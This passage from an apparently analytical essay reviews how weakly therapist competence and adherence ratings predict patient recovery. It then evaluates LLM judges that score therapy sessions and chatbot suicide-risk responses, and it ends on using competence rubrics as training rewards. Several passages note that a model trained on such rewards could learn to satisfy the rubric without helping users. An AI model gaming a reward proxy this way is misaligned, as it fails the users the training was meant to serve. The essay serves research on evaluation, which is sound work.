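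The alliance between therapist and patient is the best-studied alternative to competence as a predictor of outcome. Flückiger and colleagues (2018) pooled 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation with outcome of 0.28, with a confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.30. Under the same bell-curve assumption, about 59 in a hundred patients with an above-median alliance would do better than the median patient, compared with 55 in a hundred for above-median competence. The alliance estimate is also much more precise than the one for competence.

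Other qualities of the relationship cover a similar range. Power and colleagues list the share of variation in patients' recovery associated with each: 7.8% for the therapist's empathy, 5.7% for agreement on goals, 3.1% for positive regard and 1.4% for how credible the patient finds the treatment. Competence, at about 3%, is near the lower end.

These figures come from different kinds of evidence. Power and colleagues counted only ratings by trained observers, whereas Flückiger and colleagues included patients' own ratings of the alliance. A patient who feels better may think more warmly of the therapist, and the same patient often fills in the questionnaires on both alliance and outcome. It is also unclear how much of the association comes from therapists who are good at forming alliances and how much from patients who get on with anyone. *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome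 Relationship* (Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier findings on this were mixed.

The gap between alliance and competence disappears in the treatment of depression. *The relationship between the therapeutic alliance and clinical outcomes* (Cameron, Rodgers and Dagnan, 2018) found a correlation of 0.26 between alliance and outcome in CBT. The estimates for competence are 0.25, 0.28 and 0.38, although the first two include other therapies and all three are less precise. The three estimates also draw partly on the same studies, so they are not independent.

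### Nearly useless, or as good as anything else

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from these results. Webb and colleagues suggest that, in the therapies they reviewed, adherence and competence contribute little to whether symptoms improve. Several later findings fit this view. Adherence still has no demonstrable association with outcome in adults, the multilevel estimate for competence is close to zero, and in Stockholm neither was clearly related to improvement.

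Power and colleagues argue that competence and integrity compare well with other features of therapy, and that services should keep monitoring them. No single feature of a session predicts outcome well, so it would be unreasonable to dismiss competence for predicting weakly when empathy does too. But part of their comparison is too generous to competence. They point out that it explains 11.6% of the variation in outcome for anxiety disorders, more than any of the relationship skills. That figure is the highest from several groups of patients, and its interval reaches zero, yet they compare it with overall averages for the relationship skills.

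There is a reasonable case for using competence ratings in CBT for depression, and probably for anxiety. The case is weak for adherence ratings in adults, and for competence ratings in treatments for addiction or trauma. Even where competence ratings are most strongly associated with recovery, and predict it as well as the alliance does, they are not good enough for every purpose. A clinic could sensibly use very low scores to decide whose sessions a supervisor should review first, but it would still need to measure symptoms to find out whether those therapists' patients were getting better.

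## Why good ratings predict recovery so weakly

In adults, competence ratings correlate with recovery at about 0.17, and adherence ratings have almost no correlation with it. Researchers have proposed several reasons, which lead to different advice on training therapists or AI models towards high ratings. Better measurement would make a scale a good target if it measures the right skill inaccurately, but would direct training more precisely at the wrong skill if that is what the scale measures.

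### Errors in the ratings and the questionnaires

Random errors in either measure weaken the correlation between them, an effect called attenuation. If a harsh rater happens to score the best therapist in a study and a lenient one scores the worst, the two will look alike, and their patients' different results will seem unrelated to skill. When the errors are independent,

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the outcome).

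Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities estimates the correlation researchers would find if both measures were perfectly reliable. Vallis, Shaw and Dobson found a reliability of 0.59 for the CTRS. If the outcome questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80, the square root is 0.69, and the observed correlation of 0.17 gives an estimate of 0.25. If the rating's reliability is only 0.27, the estimate rises to 0.37.

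The figure of 0.27 comes from Roth and colleagues, and it measures how well six tutors agreed on a scale of general skills, such as building an alliance and responding to emotion. The tutors had little training on the scale, and it doesn't measure skill in CBT. Their agreement on the CTS-R was 0.42, which gives an estimate of 0.29. Research teams usually agree better than that, and the average agreement of 0.82 in published studies of competence ratings gives an estimate of only 0.21.

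But agreement between raters about one recording can overstate how well researchers have measured a therapist. Only 12% of the variation in Goldberg and colleagues' CTRS totals was between therapists. By the Spearman–Brown formula, even an average over five sessions would have a reliability of only 0.41, which gives an estimate of 0.30.

Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation for adherence only from 0.06 to 0.09, with reliabilities of 0.59 and 0.80, and it leaves a correlation of zero unchanged. The correction also widens the confidence interval for competence from 0.07–0.26 to 0.10–0.38. It deals only with random error, not with mistakes that all the raters share.

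For a reward signal, random error is the least worrying of the explanations, because developers can reduce it by collecting more ratings.

### Therapists who are too alike

Skill can't predict much about recovery when the therapists are all about equally skilled. Power and colleagues note that clinical trials deliberately reduce the differences between therapists through extra training, supervision and monitoring. Some rating scales also have a narrow range, which hides part of the remaining difference. Power and colleagues therefore think the correlation could be stronger in routine care.

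The standard correction for a restricted range is

R = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)),

where r is the correlation in the narrow group and u is how many times wider the spread of skill is in the full group. If the full spread is twice as wide, 0.17 becomes 0.34/1.04, or about 0.33. The factor of two is only an assumption, but a large difference is plausible. Goldberg and colleagues' community therapists nearly doubled their average CTRS score after training, so a trial that admits only trained therapists excludes a large part of the scale.

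Studies of routine care have not supported the prediction so far. Branson and colleagues found no linear relationship between competence and improvement among 43 therapists. In the Stockholm clinics, where CTS-R scores ranged from 28 to 54, competence was also unrelated to improvement. However, *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* acknowledges that those clinics had spent years promoting evidence-based treatment and employed psychologists with a year's training in CBT. Their therapists may have been nearly as select a group as those in a trial.

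The formula also assumes a linear relationship between competence and recovery. If competence matters mainly at the extremes, adding very poor therapists to a study would raise the correlation, but making a "good enough" therapist slightly better would still not help patients.

On this explanation, the scale still has a limited use as a reward. A language model's early attempts at counselling may vary far more than licensed therapists' work, so the scores could help train it to avoid bad replies. Once most replies are adequate, higher scores might mean very little.

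### Giving each patient what they need

Responsive therapists adjust what they do to what the patient needs at that moment. Stiles, Honos-Webb and Surko argued in *Responsiveness in Psychotherapy* (1998) that this responsiveness can make an effective technique look useless. Suppose three patients need one, three and five doses of a technique. A good therapist gives each the number they need, and all three recover. The dose varied but the result didn't, so the dose cannot predict the result, even though none of the patients would have recovered without the technique.

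The correlation can even be negative. *The Responsiveness Problem in Psychotherapy* (Kramer and Stiles, 2015) gives the example of psychodynamic therapists, who may have to repeat and rephrase an interpretation for patients with little insight. Those patients may still do worse than insightful patients who needed to hear it only once. The table shows how this could happen, using invented numbers for points of improvement on a questionnaire.

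| Patient | Doses needed and given | Improvement without the technique | Improvement with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Carla | 5 | 0 | 8 |

Patients who received more doses improved less, with a correlation of −1 between dose and improvement. Yet the technique helped every patient, and Carla most. A researcher who saw only the doses and the final results might recommend dropping the technique.

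Positive correlations can mislead too. Stiles and colleagues observe that a positive correlation may appear when some patients get too little of a technique, and that the size of the correlation then reflects the shortage rather than the technique's importance.

There is good evidence that therapists adjust in this way. Stiles and colleagues describe a study of depression treatment in which therapists used different mixtures of techniques with patients who were over-involved in relationships and patients who kept their distance, and the two groups had roughly equal results. *Therapist-patient correspondence in internet-based CBT for chronic pain* found adjustment in writing too, with explanations more prominent and reminders less prominent in messages to patients who asked more about the treatment material.

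When therapists use a technique may matter more than how often they use it. In a 1991 study by McCullough and colleagues, how often therapists used each technique was unrelated to outcome. But patients did better when they responded to interpretations with emotion, and worse when they responded to the therapist's interventions defensively. This fits the idea that good therapists choose the right moment, although defensive patients might do worse whatever the therapist says.

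Experiments don't entirely avoid the problem, because people compensate. In the early 1980s, Cox and colleagues had interviewers use four contrasting styles with mothers whose children had been referred for help. The mothers disclosed very similar amounts of information and feeling in all four. An interviewer who asks fewer questions, for example, can leave longer silences, giving the other person more time to talk.

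Responsiveness is also a convenient excuse, because it can explain a positive, negative or zero correlation. Kramer and Stiles reviewed 178 works that cited the 1998 article and found that 120 only acknowledged the problem, for instance to explain an unexpected result. The explanation is persuasive only when researchers show that therapists adjusted to what their patients needed.

Responsiveness explains the results on adherence better than those on competence. Competence raters judge whether a technique suited the patient, so their scores already partly reflect what the patient needed. Alliance ratings do too, and only 2% of the 295 studies that Flückiger and colleagues pooled found a negative correlation between alliance and outcome. If responsiveness were the main reason for the weak results, adherence should predict recovery worst, and alliance and competence should predict it better,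 which is roughly the pattern in adults. The correlation for competence is still low, perhaps because someone who hears one session often can't tell what the patient needed.

Some studies have examined whether adherence suits some patients better than others. Collyer and colleagues cite one in which stricter adherence was associated with worse results for poorly motivated patients and made no difference to motivated ones. Studies of the alliance between therapist and patient disagree. One linked strict adherence to worse results when the alliance was poor, while another found that adherence helped more when the alliance was weak. A third study found the best results at medium adherence, but the Stockholm researchers looked for the same pattern and did not find it.

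A reward that counts techniques would teach a model to give everyone Carla's five doses. A developer who noticed the zero correlation and removed the technique from the rubric would leave Carla without help. To avoid both mistakes, the judge has to know enough about the user to decide how much of the technique was appropriate.

### Patients who make their therapists look skilful

Attenuation, restricted range and responsiveness all suggest that 0.17 understates the value of competence. The figure could also be too high, because patients who are easy to treat or already recovering can make their therapists look skilful.

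Stiles and colleagues quote a review of interpersonal therapy for depression which concluded that characteristics of both patient and therapist influenced every rating of session quality and competence. They also describe a study in which patients who were more engaged with their feelings before the therapist spoke rated the therapist's responses as more helpful.

*Successful and Less Successful Psychotherapies Compared* examined three therapists, each with one patient who did well and one who did less well. A therapist could differ between her two patients in how well she built a collaboration, how actively she used techniques and how she resolved an impasse. A rater would reasonably give her a higher score in the successful case. But six cases are too few to tell whether she failed to adapt to the harder patient or whether any therapist would have struggled.

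Some of the correlation between competence and outcome may also come from the alliance. Suppose, for illustration, that competence and alliance correlate at 0.4. Since alliance correlates with outcome at 0.28, this overlap alone would produce a correlation of 0.4 × 0.28, or about 0.11, between competence and outcome. That would leave about a third of the observed 0.17 for competence itself.

Researchers should control for the alliance if a friendly patient produces both a good alliance and a high competence rating. But Power and colleagues argue that technical and relational skills strengthen each other. For example, a therapist who gives a convincing reason for the treatment may win the patient's trust and agreement on goals. If competence helps patients by improving the alliance, controlling for the alliance would remove part of the benefit researchers want to measure.

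Confounding can also hide a benefit. If a clinic sends its most difficult patients to its best therapists, those therapists may have ordinary results despite their skill. Randomly assigning patients to therapists would prevent this.

Role plays remove differences between patients, but they may also remove too much of what happens in real therapy. The Stockholm researchers found only two studies that compared competence in role plays with competence in real sessions, covering 88 and 14 cases, and both suggested a weak association.

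AI developers can avoid part of this problem by having annotators compare two replies to the same message, since neither reply then benefits from an easier user. The problem returns when raters score whole conversations, because a user who was already feeling better may have made the model look helpful. A reward based on such scores would partly reward the model for the users it happened to get.

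### Interpersonal skill and the differences between therapists

Some therapists get better results than others. The therapist effect is the share of variation in outcome that lies between therapists. It limits how well any lasting trait of a therapist could predict recovery, because a trait that a therapist brings to every patient can't explain why one of those patients recovers and another doesn't. The trait's correlation with outcome can be no higher than the square root of the therapist effect.

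*Therapist effects in real-world rehabilitation outcomes* puts the plausible range of practitioner effects across psychotherapy, surgery and medicine at 3–10%, although extreme estimates run from 0% to 47%. The effects are smaller in online therapy. *Routine Online Psychological Therapy in an Insurance-Based Care Setting* analysed 1,221 courses of treatment by 91 therapists. *A secondary analysis investigating therapist-effects in a guided internet-based intervention for adults* used three trials in which therapists supported people with depressive symptoms through an internet programme.

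| Setting and outcome | Therapist effect | Highest possible correlation for a lasting trait |
|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapy, surgery and medicine | 3–10% | 0.17–0.32 |
| Routine online therapy, anxiety | 2.9% | 0.17 |
| Routine online therapy, depression | 1.5% | 0.12 |
| Routine online therapy, stress | 0% | 0 |
| Guided internet programmes, depressive symptoms | 0.2–0.7% | 0.04–0.08 |

The corrected correlations of 0.33 and 0.37 would account for 11% and 14% of the variation in outcome, both above the plausible range. Such high values could be right only if a therapist's competence varies a good deal from patient to patient. Goldberg and colleagues' data suggest that it may, but some of the variation they found was rating error.

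In internet-based therapy, Flückiger and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between alliance and outcome, 0.275, as in face-to-face therapy. If therapist effects are generally as small online as in the two analyses above, most of that correlation would have to come from differences between patients, or from how well a particular patient and therapist suit each other, rather than from therapists' lasting skill at forming alliances.

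Because a therapist treats many patients, even a therapist effect of 5% makes it worth finding out what the better therapists do differently. Hill, Spiegel and colleagues (2017), in *Therapist Expertise in Psychotherapy Revisited*, consider relational skill more fundamental than technique, though they stress that the two are intertwined. They disclose that they favour psychodynamic and humanistic approaches, which may influence their view.

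One study compared sessions of psychodynamic therapy and CBT with experts' descriptions of what each should ideally look like. In both treatments, outcomes were better when sessions more closely resembled the psychodynamic ideal, but resemblance to the CBT ideal didn't predict outcomes in either. A scale that rates sessions by how well they match ideal CBT could therefore miss what was helping CBT patients.

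The CTRS includes items on understanding, interpersonal effectiveness and collaboration, but these contribute at most 18 of its 66 points. Raters also score only the recorded session, so if the patient is friendly and cooperative, they may never hear how the therapist copes with hostility or silence.

In a 2009 study by Timothy Anderson and colleagues, therapists watched short videos of difficult moments with clients and answered aloud as if they were the therapist. Raters scored the recorded answers for qualities such as warmth, empathy, persuasiveness and verbal fluency. The 25 therapists had treated 1,141 clients at a university counselling centre, and those who scored higher had clients who improved more. A questionnaire about the therapists' own social skills did not predict how much their clients improved.

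In 2016, Anderson's team reported that the scores trainees got on the test before their training predicted how well their clients did more than a year later, at least in short treatments. The trainees took the test before they met these clients, so the clients' improvement can't have raised the scores.

The test has advantages over ordinary session ratings because every therapist faces the same difficult patients. The Stockholm role plays also gave every therapist the same patient, but the experts scored them for CBT skill, and the study found no link between those scores and recovery. Interpersonal skill may therefore matter more than CBT skill, but the two studies differed in patients, treatments and size. Anderson's first study had only 25 therapists, and neither of his studies shows that teaching therapists to score higher would help their patients.

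Interpersonal skill may also be hard to rate in ordinary sessions. Roth's tutors agreed less on the general scale, which covers relational skills, than on either CBT scale. Test developers can make rating easier by choosing the moments that therapists must respond to, and AI developers can likewise test every model with the same angry or withdrawn user.

If the scale doesn't measure the skill that helps patients, its scores are a poor reward for training a model, however accurately people apply it. More raters would make the scores more consistent, but the model would then learn more efficiently to do things that make little difference to recovery.

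### Studies that would separate the explanations

Several of these explanations may be true at once. Random error certainly weakens the correlation, and responsiveness is a convincing reason to distrust counts of techniques. The idea that the ratings miss interpersonal skill is promising, but the evidence comes from few therapists. The table shows what each explanation would mean for the scale and how researchers could test it.

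| Reason for the weak correlation | Is the scale a usable target? | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Yes, with enough raters and sessions | Add raters and see whether the correlation rises as the formula predicts |
| Therapists too alike | Yes, for improving poor work | Include untrained and expert therapists, and assign patients at random |
| Responsiveness | Not if it counts techniques; perhaps if raters judge what the patient needed | Assess patients' needs, then randomly give them tailored or fixed treatment |
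| Easy or improving patients | No, unless researchers can remove the patient's influence | Predict each patient's recovery from the therapist's ratings with other patients |
| Missing interpersonal skill | No, until the scale measures that skill | Give the same therapists a CBT rating and Anderson's test, and compare the predictions |

Some of these tests would need very large samples. If one rater's reliability is 0.59, using four raters would raise the expected correlation between ratings and recovery only from 0.17 to 0.20. If one rater's reliability is only 0.27, the correlation should rise to 0.25, a larger increase that would be easier to detect.

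Rating therapists on their sessions with other patients would prevent an easy patient from inflating the score. But this method can detect only skill that therapists carry from one patient to the next, so the size of the therapist effect limits the correlation it can find. A correlation near zero could mean that competence doesn't matter, or that it depends on the patient.

The trial protocol *Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders* discusses another design, in which each therapist delivers two or more treatments. If the same therapists get the best results in all of them, they probably have a general skill that a scale for one treatment could miss. If different therapists do best in different treatments, technique specific to each treatment is a more likely explanation.

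The most direct test of the scale as a target would be to randomly assign half the therapists to training meant to raise their ratings and then compare the patients' recovery. If the ratings rose and the patients did no better, the scale would have failed as a target for that training, whatever the reason. If the training raised ratings by one standard deviation and the correlation of 0.17 was entirely causal, patients would improve by an extra 0.17 standard deviations. With ten patients per therapist, and 5% of the variation in recovery due to differences between therapists, researchers would need about 160 therapists and nearly 1,600 patients for an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. That is about ten times as many therapists as in the average study that Power and colleagues pooled.

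## Replacing the human rater with a model

Yim, Muran and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the application of large language models in coding the experiencing scale*, report how long it takes to rate how deeply patients explore their feelings. A rater needs at least 20 hours of training, and then about two hours to score a 50-minute session. A trial with 1,600 patients would need at least one session scored per patient, which would take 3,200 hours at that speed. Pillai and colleagues note that community clinics rarely rate sessions systematically, so their therapists seldom get timely feedback on what they did.

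### From trained classifiers to LLM judges

The early automatic raters were classifiers, programs that learn from many labelled examples how to label new ones. *Rate My Therapist* (2015) showed that software could sort recordings of drug and alcohol counselling into high and low empathy. Most of the later work on fidelity dealt with motivational interviewing, according to the review *Natural language processing for mental health interventions* (2023).

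*Automated quality assessment of cognitive behavioral therapy sessions* (Flemotomos, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) trained a classifier to predict whether a CBT session had reached the pass mark of 40 on the CTRS. The data were 1,118 sessions from community clinics, scored by doctoral-level experts. Software transcribed the recordings with a word error rate of 46%, although fillers such as "um" accounted for many of the errors. The classifier was built on BERT, an early language model, and its best version had an F1 score of 72.6%. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and here it gave passes and fails equal weight. A program that failed every session would have classified 76% of them correctly, but its F1 score would have been only 43%.

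Torrey Creed, a member of that team, then planned with other colleagues to build automatic CBT ratings into software for community clinics (*Enhancing the quality of cognitive behavioral therapy in community mental health*, 2022).

An LLM judge doesn't need a large collection of rated sessions, and a developer can ask it to quote the passages behind each score. Yim and colleagues had ChatGPT score 79 transcripts from their scale's manual. When the prompt included five worked examples, the ICC between ChatGPT's ratings and the manual's scores was 0.67 for the patient's typical level and 0.71 for the highest level reached.

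Those figures may be too high. The model could have seen the manual during its training. For worked examples, the researchers also chose the transcripts it had rated least accurately and then left them out of the test, which removed some of the hardest cases.

Researchers have mostly used LLM judges to score chatbots or role-played therapy, as in TherapyGym, a system for training therapy chatbots. Pillai and colleagues tested whether such judges could rate human therapists treating real patients.

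### Sixty items in real sessions

The recordings came from a trial in which therapists offered eight weekly sessions of CBT to people with schizophrenia or another psychotic illness. Between them, two expert supervisors rated 30 of the 318 sessions on the 60 items of the CTS-Psy, which gave 1,800 yes-or-no judgements. Both supervisors rated ten of the sessions, and their agreement on those ten gave a kappa of 0.71. The other 288 sessions had no expert ratings.

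Pillai and colleagues used three models that could run on their own computers, so no transcript had to leave the building. They varied how many items a model scored at once, from all 60 down to the six in a single category. They also compared three procedures:

- **Score first:** the model scored each item and then justified the score.
- **Evidence first:** the model extracted relevant passages, compared them with the item and then scored it.
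- **Self-criticism:** the model worked from evidence, a second copy criticised the result, and the first copy revised it.

Qwen3.5-9B reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72, the best of any setting, by working from evidence, one category at a time. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of items credited by the supervisors that the judge also credited, and the share of items they marked as failures that the judge also marked as failures. A judge that credited everything would get 1 on the first and 0 on the second, for an average of 0.50. Scoring before looking for evidence lowered Qwen's result to 0.67, and self-criticism lowered it to 0.65.

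The same setting had a kappa of 0.46 with the supervisors, well below the supervisors' 0.71 with each other. Gemma4-26B reached 0.50 when it scored all 60 items together with a self-critique step, so the best setting depends on the measure. The 0.72 is probably a little too high, because Pillai and colleagues picked it from 45 combinations of model, grouping and procedure, all tested on the same 30 sessions, and it was the highest of three runs with identical settings.

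Accuracy varied greatly between categories. It was 0.87 for social skills training, where the items cover visible events such as a role play, 0.71 for homework and 0.68 for the agenda. It was between 0.53 and 0.55 for guided discovery, feedback and collaboration, barely better than guessing. Guided discovery was one of the two items on which Therapist B clearly beat Therapist A in the example of Dana, so a judge like this could easily miss why B's session was better.

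Pillai and colleagues then applied the judge to 102 sessions from a separate trial, without expert ratings. One therapist had given 13 patients CBT and nine supportive contact. The CBT sessions scored significantly higher in four of the five categories of specific techniques, but not in guided discovery. In the original trial, scores for social skills training rose from 1.3 to 3.2 out of 6 in weeks seven and eight, when the manual prescribes it. As with the ratings in the Oslo trial, both results show which techniques the therapists used, but not how well they used them.

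The model also wrote advice for the therapist on the three lowest-scoring techniques in each session. Three experts rated this advice 4.6 out of 5 for being concrete enough to act on. They also rated its clarity and whether they would be comfortable giving it to a trainee, but they were not asked directly whether the model had found the right weaknesses. Guided discovery could be one of the three techniques, so a therapist could receive clear advice about a skill they had used well.

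### Correcting the judge's average error

A health service may want to know how well its therapists do overall, even if it can't trust the score for any one session. It could average the judge's scores, but the average would be wrong if the judge was too generous. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of expert-rated sessions to estimate that error and remove it:

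corrected average = judge's average on the unrated sessions + (experts' average − judge's average) on the rated sessions.

Suppose a judge credits therapists with 70% of the items in 288 sessions that experts have not rated. In 30 other sessions, the judge credits them with 68% and experts credit them with 62%. The judge's scores are 6 percentage points too high, so subtracting 6 points from 70% gives a corrected average of 64%.

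The method also shows how uncertain the result is. The standard error is

√(J²/288 + D²/30),

where J is the standard deviation of the judge's session scores and D is the standard deviation of the differences between the experts' scores and the judge's. If J is 12 points and D is 8, the standard error is 1.6, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 67%. Suppose the experts' own scores have a standard deviation of 13 points. Using only their 30 ratings would give 62%, with a wider interval of about 57% to 67%. The service would need expert ratings of about 64 sessions to match the precision that the judge adds to 30.

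The gain depends on how consistent the judge's errors are. If the judge scores some sessions too high and others too low, so that D is 15 points, the interval extends 5.5 points on either side of the average. The service would then do better to ignore the judge. The expert-rated sessions must also be a random sample of the sessions the service wants to describe, because errors measured at one clinic may not apply at another with different patients or poorer recordings.

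In Pillai and colleagues' data, the best Qwen setting needed a correction of only one percentage point, while Gemma4-26B's ratings were 8 to 28 points too high, depending mainly on the procedure. Qwen's small correction shows only that its errors nearly cancelled out, though Pillai and colleagues treat it as a sign of close alignment with the experts. If a judge wrongly credits one therapist and wrongly fails another, its average is accurate but both scores are wrong. Prediction-powered inference doesn't change either score, so it can't make a judge fit to certify individual therapists.

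### Rating chatbots on suicide risk

VERA-MH is an automated test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) compared the test's LLM judges with clinicians. They generated 90 conversations between three chatbots and simulated users whose risk ranged from none to immediate. Six clinicians, all employed by the mental health company Spring Health, rated the conversations, with three rating each one.

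Raters use the rubric to judge whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human care, was supportive and respected the limits of an AI. They mark each of these as best practice, suboptimal, potentially very harmful or not relevant. One serious fault is enough for the worst mark, so a chatbot can't make up for omitting a crisis line by being warm.

Four LLM judges used the same item wording as the clinicians. The clinicians' alpha with each other was 0.77, and the judges' alphas with the clinicians' majority verdict ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. A majority verdict contains less random error than one person's rating, so the higher alphas don't show that any judge was more reliable than a clinician. When Bentley and colleagues added GPT-4o to the clinicians as another rater, the overall alpha was 0.76, almost the same as without it.

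Overall agreement also hides the most important mistakes. The clinicians' majority gave 106 marks for serious potential harm. Each judge caught between 82 and 90 of them, so a developer who relied on one judge would have missed 15–23% of the serious faults. Repeating the test would probably not reveal most of these misses, because the judges were very consistent when they rated the same conversations again, with alphas of 0.92 to 0.98.

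Real users may be harder to judge than the simulated ones. Clinicians found the way the simulated users communicated only somewhat realistic, and their ratings of how openly a user had disclosed risk matched the intended level only 37% of the time. People who hint at suicidal thoughts are the hardest to recognise, and the test may not include the intended number of them.

### Rating artificial therapists

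In *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment in Motivational Interviewing*, Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues (2026) had one language model play a therapist, another play a patient, and a third score their conversation. They instructed the therapist model to perform at a novice, intermediate or expert level. In CBT, the average score on an 11-item form based on the CTRS rose from 0.83 for novices to 2.18 for intermediates and 4.38 for experts, out of 6. In motivational interviewing, it rose from 1.18 to 1.75 and 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5.

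This is an easy test because the judge looked for much the same behaviour that the instructions had specified. The novice was told to set agendas poorly and collaborate little, and the expert was told to ask Socratic questions and plan homework. Trainees who set an agenda but follow it badly would be harder to score.

Sixteen people also rated ten sessions of each treatment. The ICC among them was 0.87 for motivational interviewing and 0.77 for CBT, while the judge's ICC with their average was 0.96 and 0.93. As in VERA-MH, comparing the judge with an average favours the judge. When Kamaleddin and colleagues compared each person with the average of the other 15, the typical ICC was 0.94 for motivational interviewing and 0.88 for CBT, so the judge still did slightly better than a typical rater. But the raters were mostly non-specialists. Thirteen of the 16 came from an online recruitment site,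 and nobody had formally calibrated any of them on the scales.

The researchers also tried the judge on 133 published transcripts of motivational interviewing, and it classified 91.7% of them correctly as high or low quality. Because 110 were labelled high quality, answering "high" every time would have been right for 83%. The judge correctly classified 18 of the 23 low-quality sessions. The labels came from descriptions of the source videos rather than expert ratings, and the public transcripts may have been in the judge's training data.

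### Agreement, known groups and recovery

Researchers can claim that a judge agrees with experts, that it separates groups of sessions known to differ, or that its scores predict patients' recovery. Evidence for one of these claims is easy to mistake for evidence for another. The meta-analyses found almost no correlation between adherence and outcome in adults. Pillai and colleagues, by contrast, describe adherence as one of the strongest predictors of good outcomes, which would make a judge of adherence valuable to patients, but they did not compare their judge's scores with any patient's recovery.

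A model judge's agreement with experts is weak evidence that its scores track patients' outcomes. Suppose the judge's scores correlate at 0.8 with experts' competence ratings, which correlate at 0.17 with outcome. If the judge's departures from the experts are unrelated to outcome, its scores will correlate with outcome at 0.8 × 0.17, or about 0.14. Without that assumption, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.46 to 0.73. Narrowing that range requires comparing the judge's scores with patients' outcomes directly.

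Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of large language model rating scales*, compared a language model's ratings with patients' symptoms, but the model rated the patient's engagement rather than the therapist's skill. They had it rate 1,131 sessions with 155 patients on 120 questions and kept the eight that worked best, most of them about homework and effort between sessions. Patients with higher scores tended to have fewer symptoms at session 25 (r = −0.30).

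That correlation is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the eight questions partly for their association with the same symptom scores. When they chose questions using some patients and tested them on others, the association remained, but its confidence interval nearly reached zero. The researchers also predicted how many symptoms patients had rather than how much their symptoms had changed, so the association may have arisen because patients who were less ill from the start found homework easier.

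Other researchers have looked for signs of recovery in the text of therapy conversations. In 2019, Ewbank and colleagues used deep learning to compare the content of therapy with its results. Patients were less likely to improve when more of the conversation had nothing to do with therapy, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Psychotherapy Outcomes*. *Natural language processing models for predicting treatment outcomes* found that messages between patients and therapists in internet-based CBT predicted later symptoms slightly, but possibly no better than the patients' earlier symptom scores did. To be useful, a model judge would have to provide information that a symptom questionnaire, which takes a few minutes to fill in, doesn't already provide.

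In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) had a language model score 1,573 sessions and found that clients disclosed slightly more after a therapist's empathic or exploratory remark. They call disclosure and expressed emotion client outcomes, but both happen during the session, and neither shows whether the client recovered. The same model scored the therapist's remark and the client's reply, so errors common to both scores could explain part of the link.

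| Study | Agreement with human raters | Separates known groups | Predicts recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flemotomos and colleagues | F1 of 72.6% for pass or fail | Not tested | Not tested |
| Yim and colleagues | ICC 0.67 and 0.71 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pillai and colleagues | Kappa 0.46 | Yes, CBT from supportive contact | Not tested |
| Bentley and colleagues | Alpha 0.77 to 0.82 | Not tested | Not tested |
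| Kamaleddin and colleagues | ICC 0.96 and 0.93, mostly non-specialist raters | Yes, artificial novices from experts | Not tested |
| Chen, Jin and colleagues | ICC 0.60 to 0.81 | Not tested | Not tested; disclosure and emotion in the session only |
| Eberhardt and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Weakly, from the patient's engagement |

None of these studies tested whether a judge's rating of a therapist's competence predicts recovery.

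### Inherited blind spots

A classifier trained on experts' scores improves by copying whatever influenced the experts, including their prejudices. This may have happened in a study by Flemotomos and colleagues. Using only the therapist's words, the best version of their classifier had an F1 score of 65.5%, slightly below the 67.7% of a much simpler program based on word frequencies. The classifier reached 72.6% only when it was also given information about the clinic, the kind of care and patients, and how far along the therapist was in training.

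The human raters had usually known these facts too. Therapists may actually improve with training, or raters may expect them to and score them higher. Either would make the classifier more accurate, and Flemotomos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which happened. They are somewhat reassured by the raters' ICC of 0.84 in calibration exercises, where only one rater in each group had this information. But because the other raters didn't know the clinic, their agreement can't show how a clinic's reputation affects scores.

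An LLM judge can inherit blind spots even if it was never trained on experts' scores. Some come from the scale. The CTRS has no item for exposure, so a judge that follows it has nowhere to record that a therapist handled exposure badly. Others come from the way developers choose between judges. Suppose experts tend not to notice when patients agree with everything just to please the therapist. A prompt that makes the judge lower the score for this will produce disagreement with the experts in those sessions, so a developer who keeps the prompt with the highest agreement will discard it. Prediction-powered inference can't correct the experts' errors either, because it moves the judge's average towards the experts' average even where the experts are wrong.

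A judge that reads only transcripts, as Pillai and colleagues' models did, also misses the therapist's tone of voice.

Comparing judges by how well they predict recovery would avoid rewarding them for copying the experts' mistakes. Automation makes the rating much faster. Eberhardt and colleagues' model took about 60 hours on one desktop computer to answer all 120 questions about the 1,131 sessions. At that speed, it could rate 1,600 sessions in about 85 hours, while a human rater who spends two hours on each would need 3,200. Researchers would still have to follow the patients for months to find out which judge predicted recovery best.

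## Using a competence scale as a training reward

A model judge is fast enough to score every attempt a policy makes during training, so a developer can use a competence scale as the reward. The policy is then under far stronger pressure to score well than the therapists were in studies of competence and recovery.

### From criteria to a policy update

*Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to manage mildly raised blood pressure. The rubric has five yes-or-no criteria. The reply should acknowledge the user's symptoms, suggest changes in diet or exercise, recommend seeing a healthcare provider, avoid a definite diagnosis and have a suitable tone. An LLM judge checks the reply against each criterion. A reply that meets all but the one about diagnosis gets a reward of 4/5, or 0.8.

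Some criteria matter more than others. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls had a weight of 0.9, which a reply earned by avoiding the mistake. The reward is

R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

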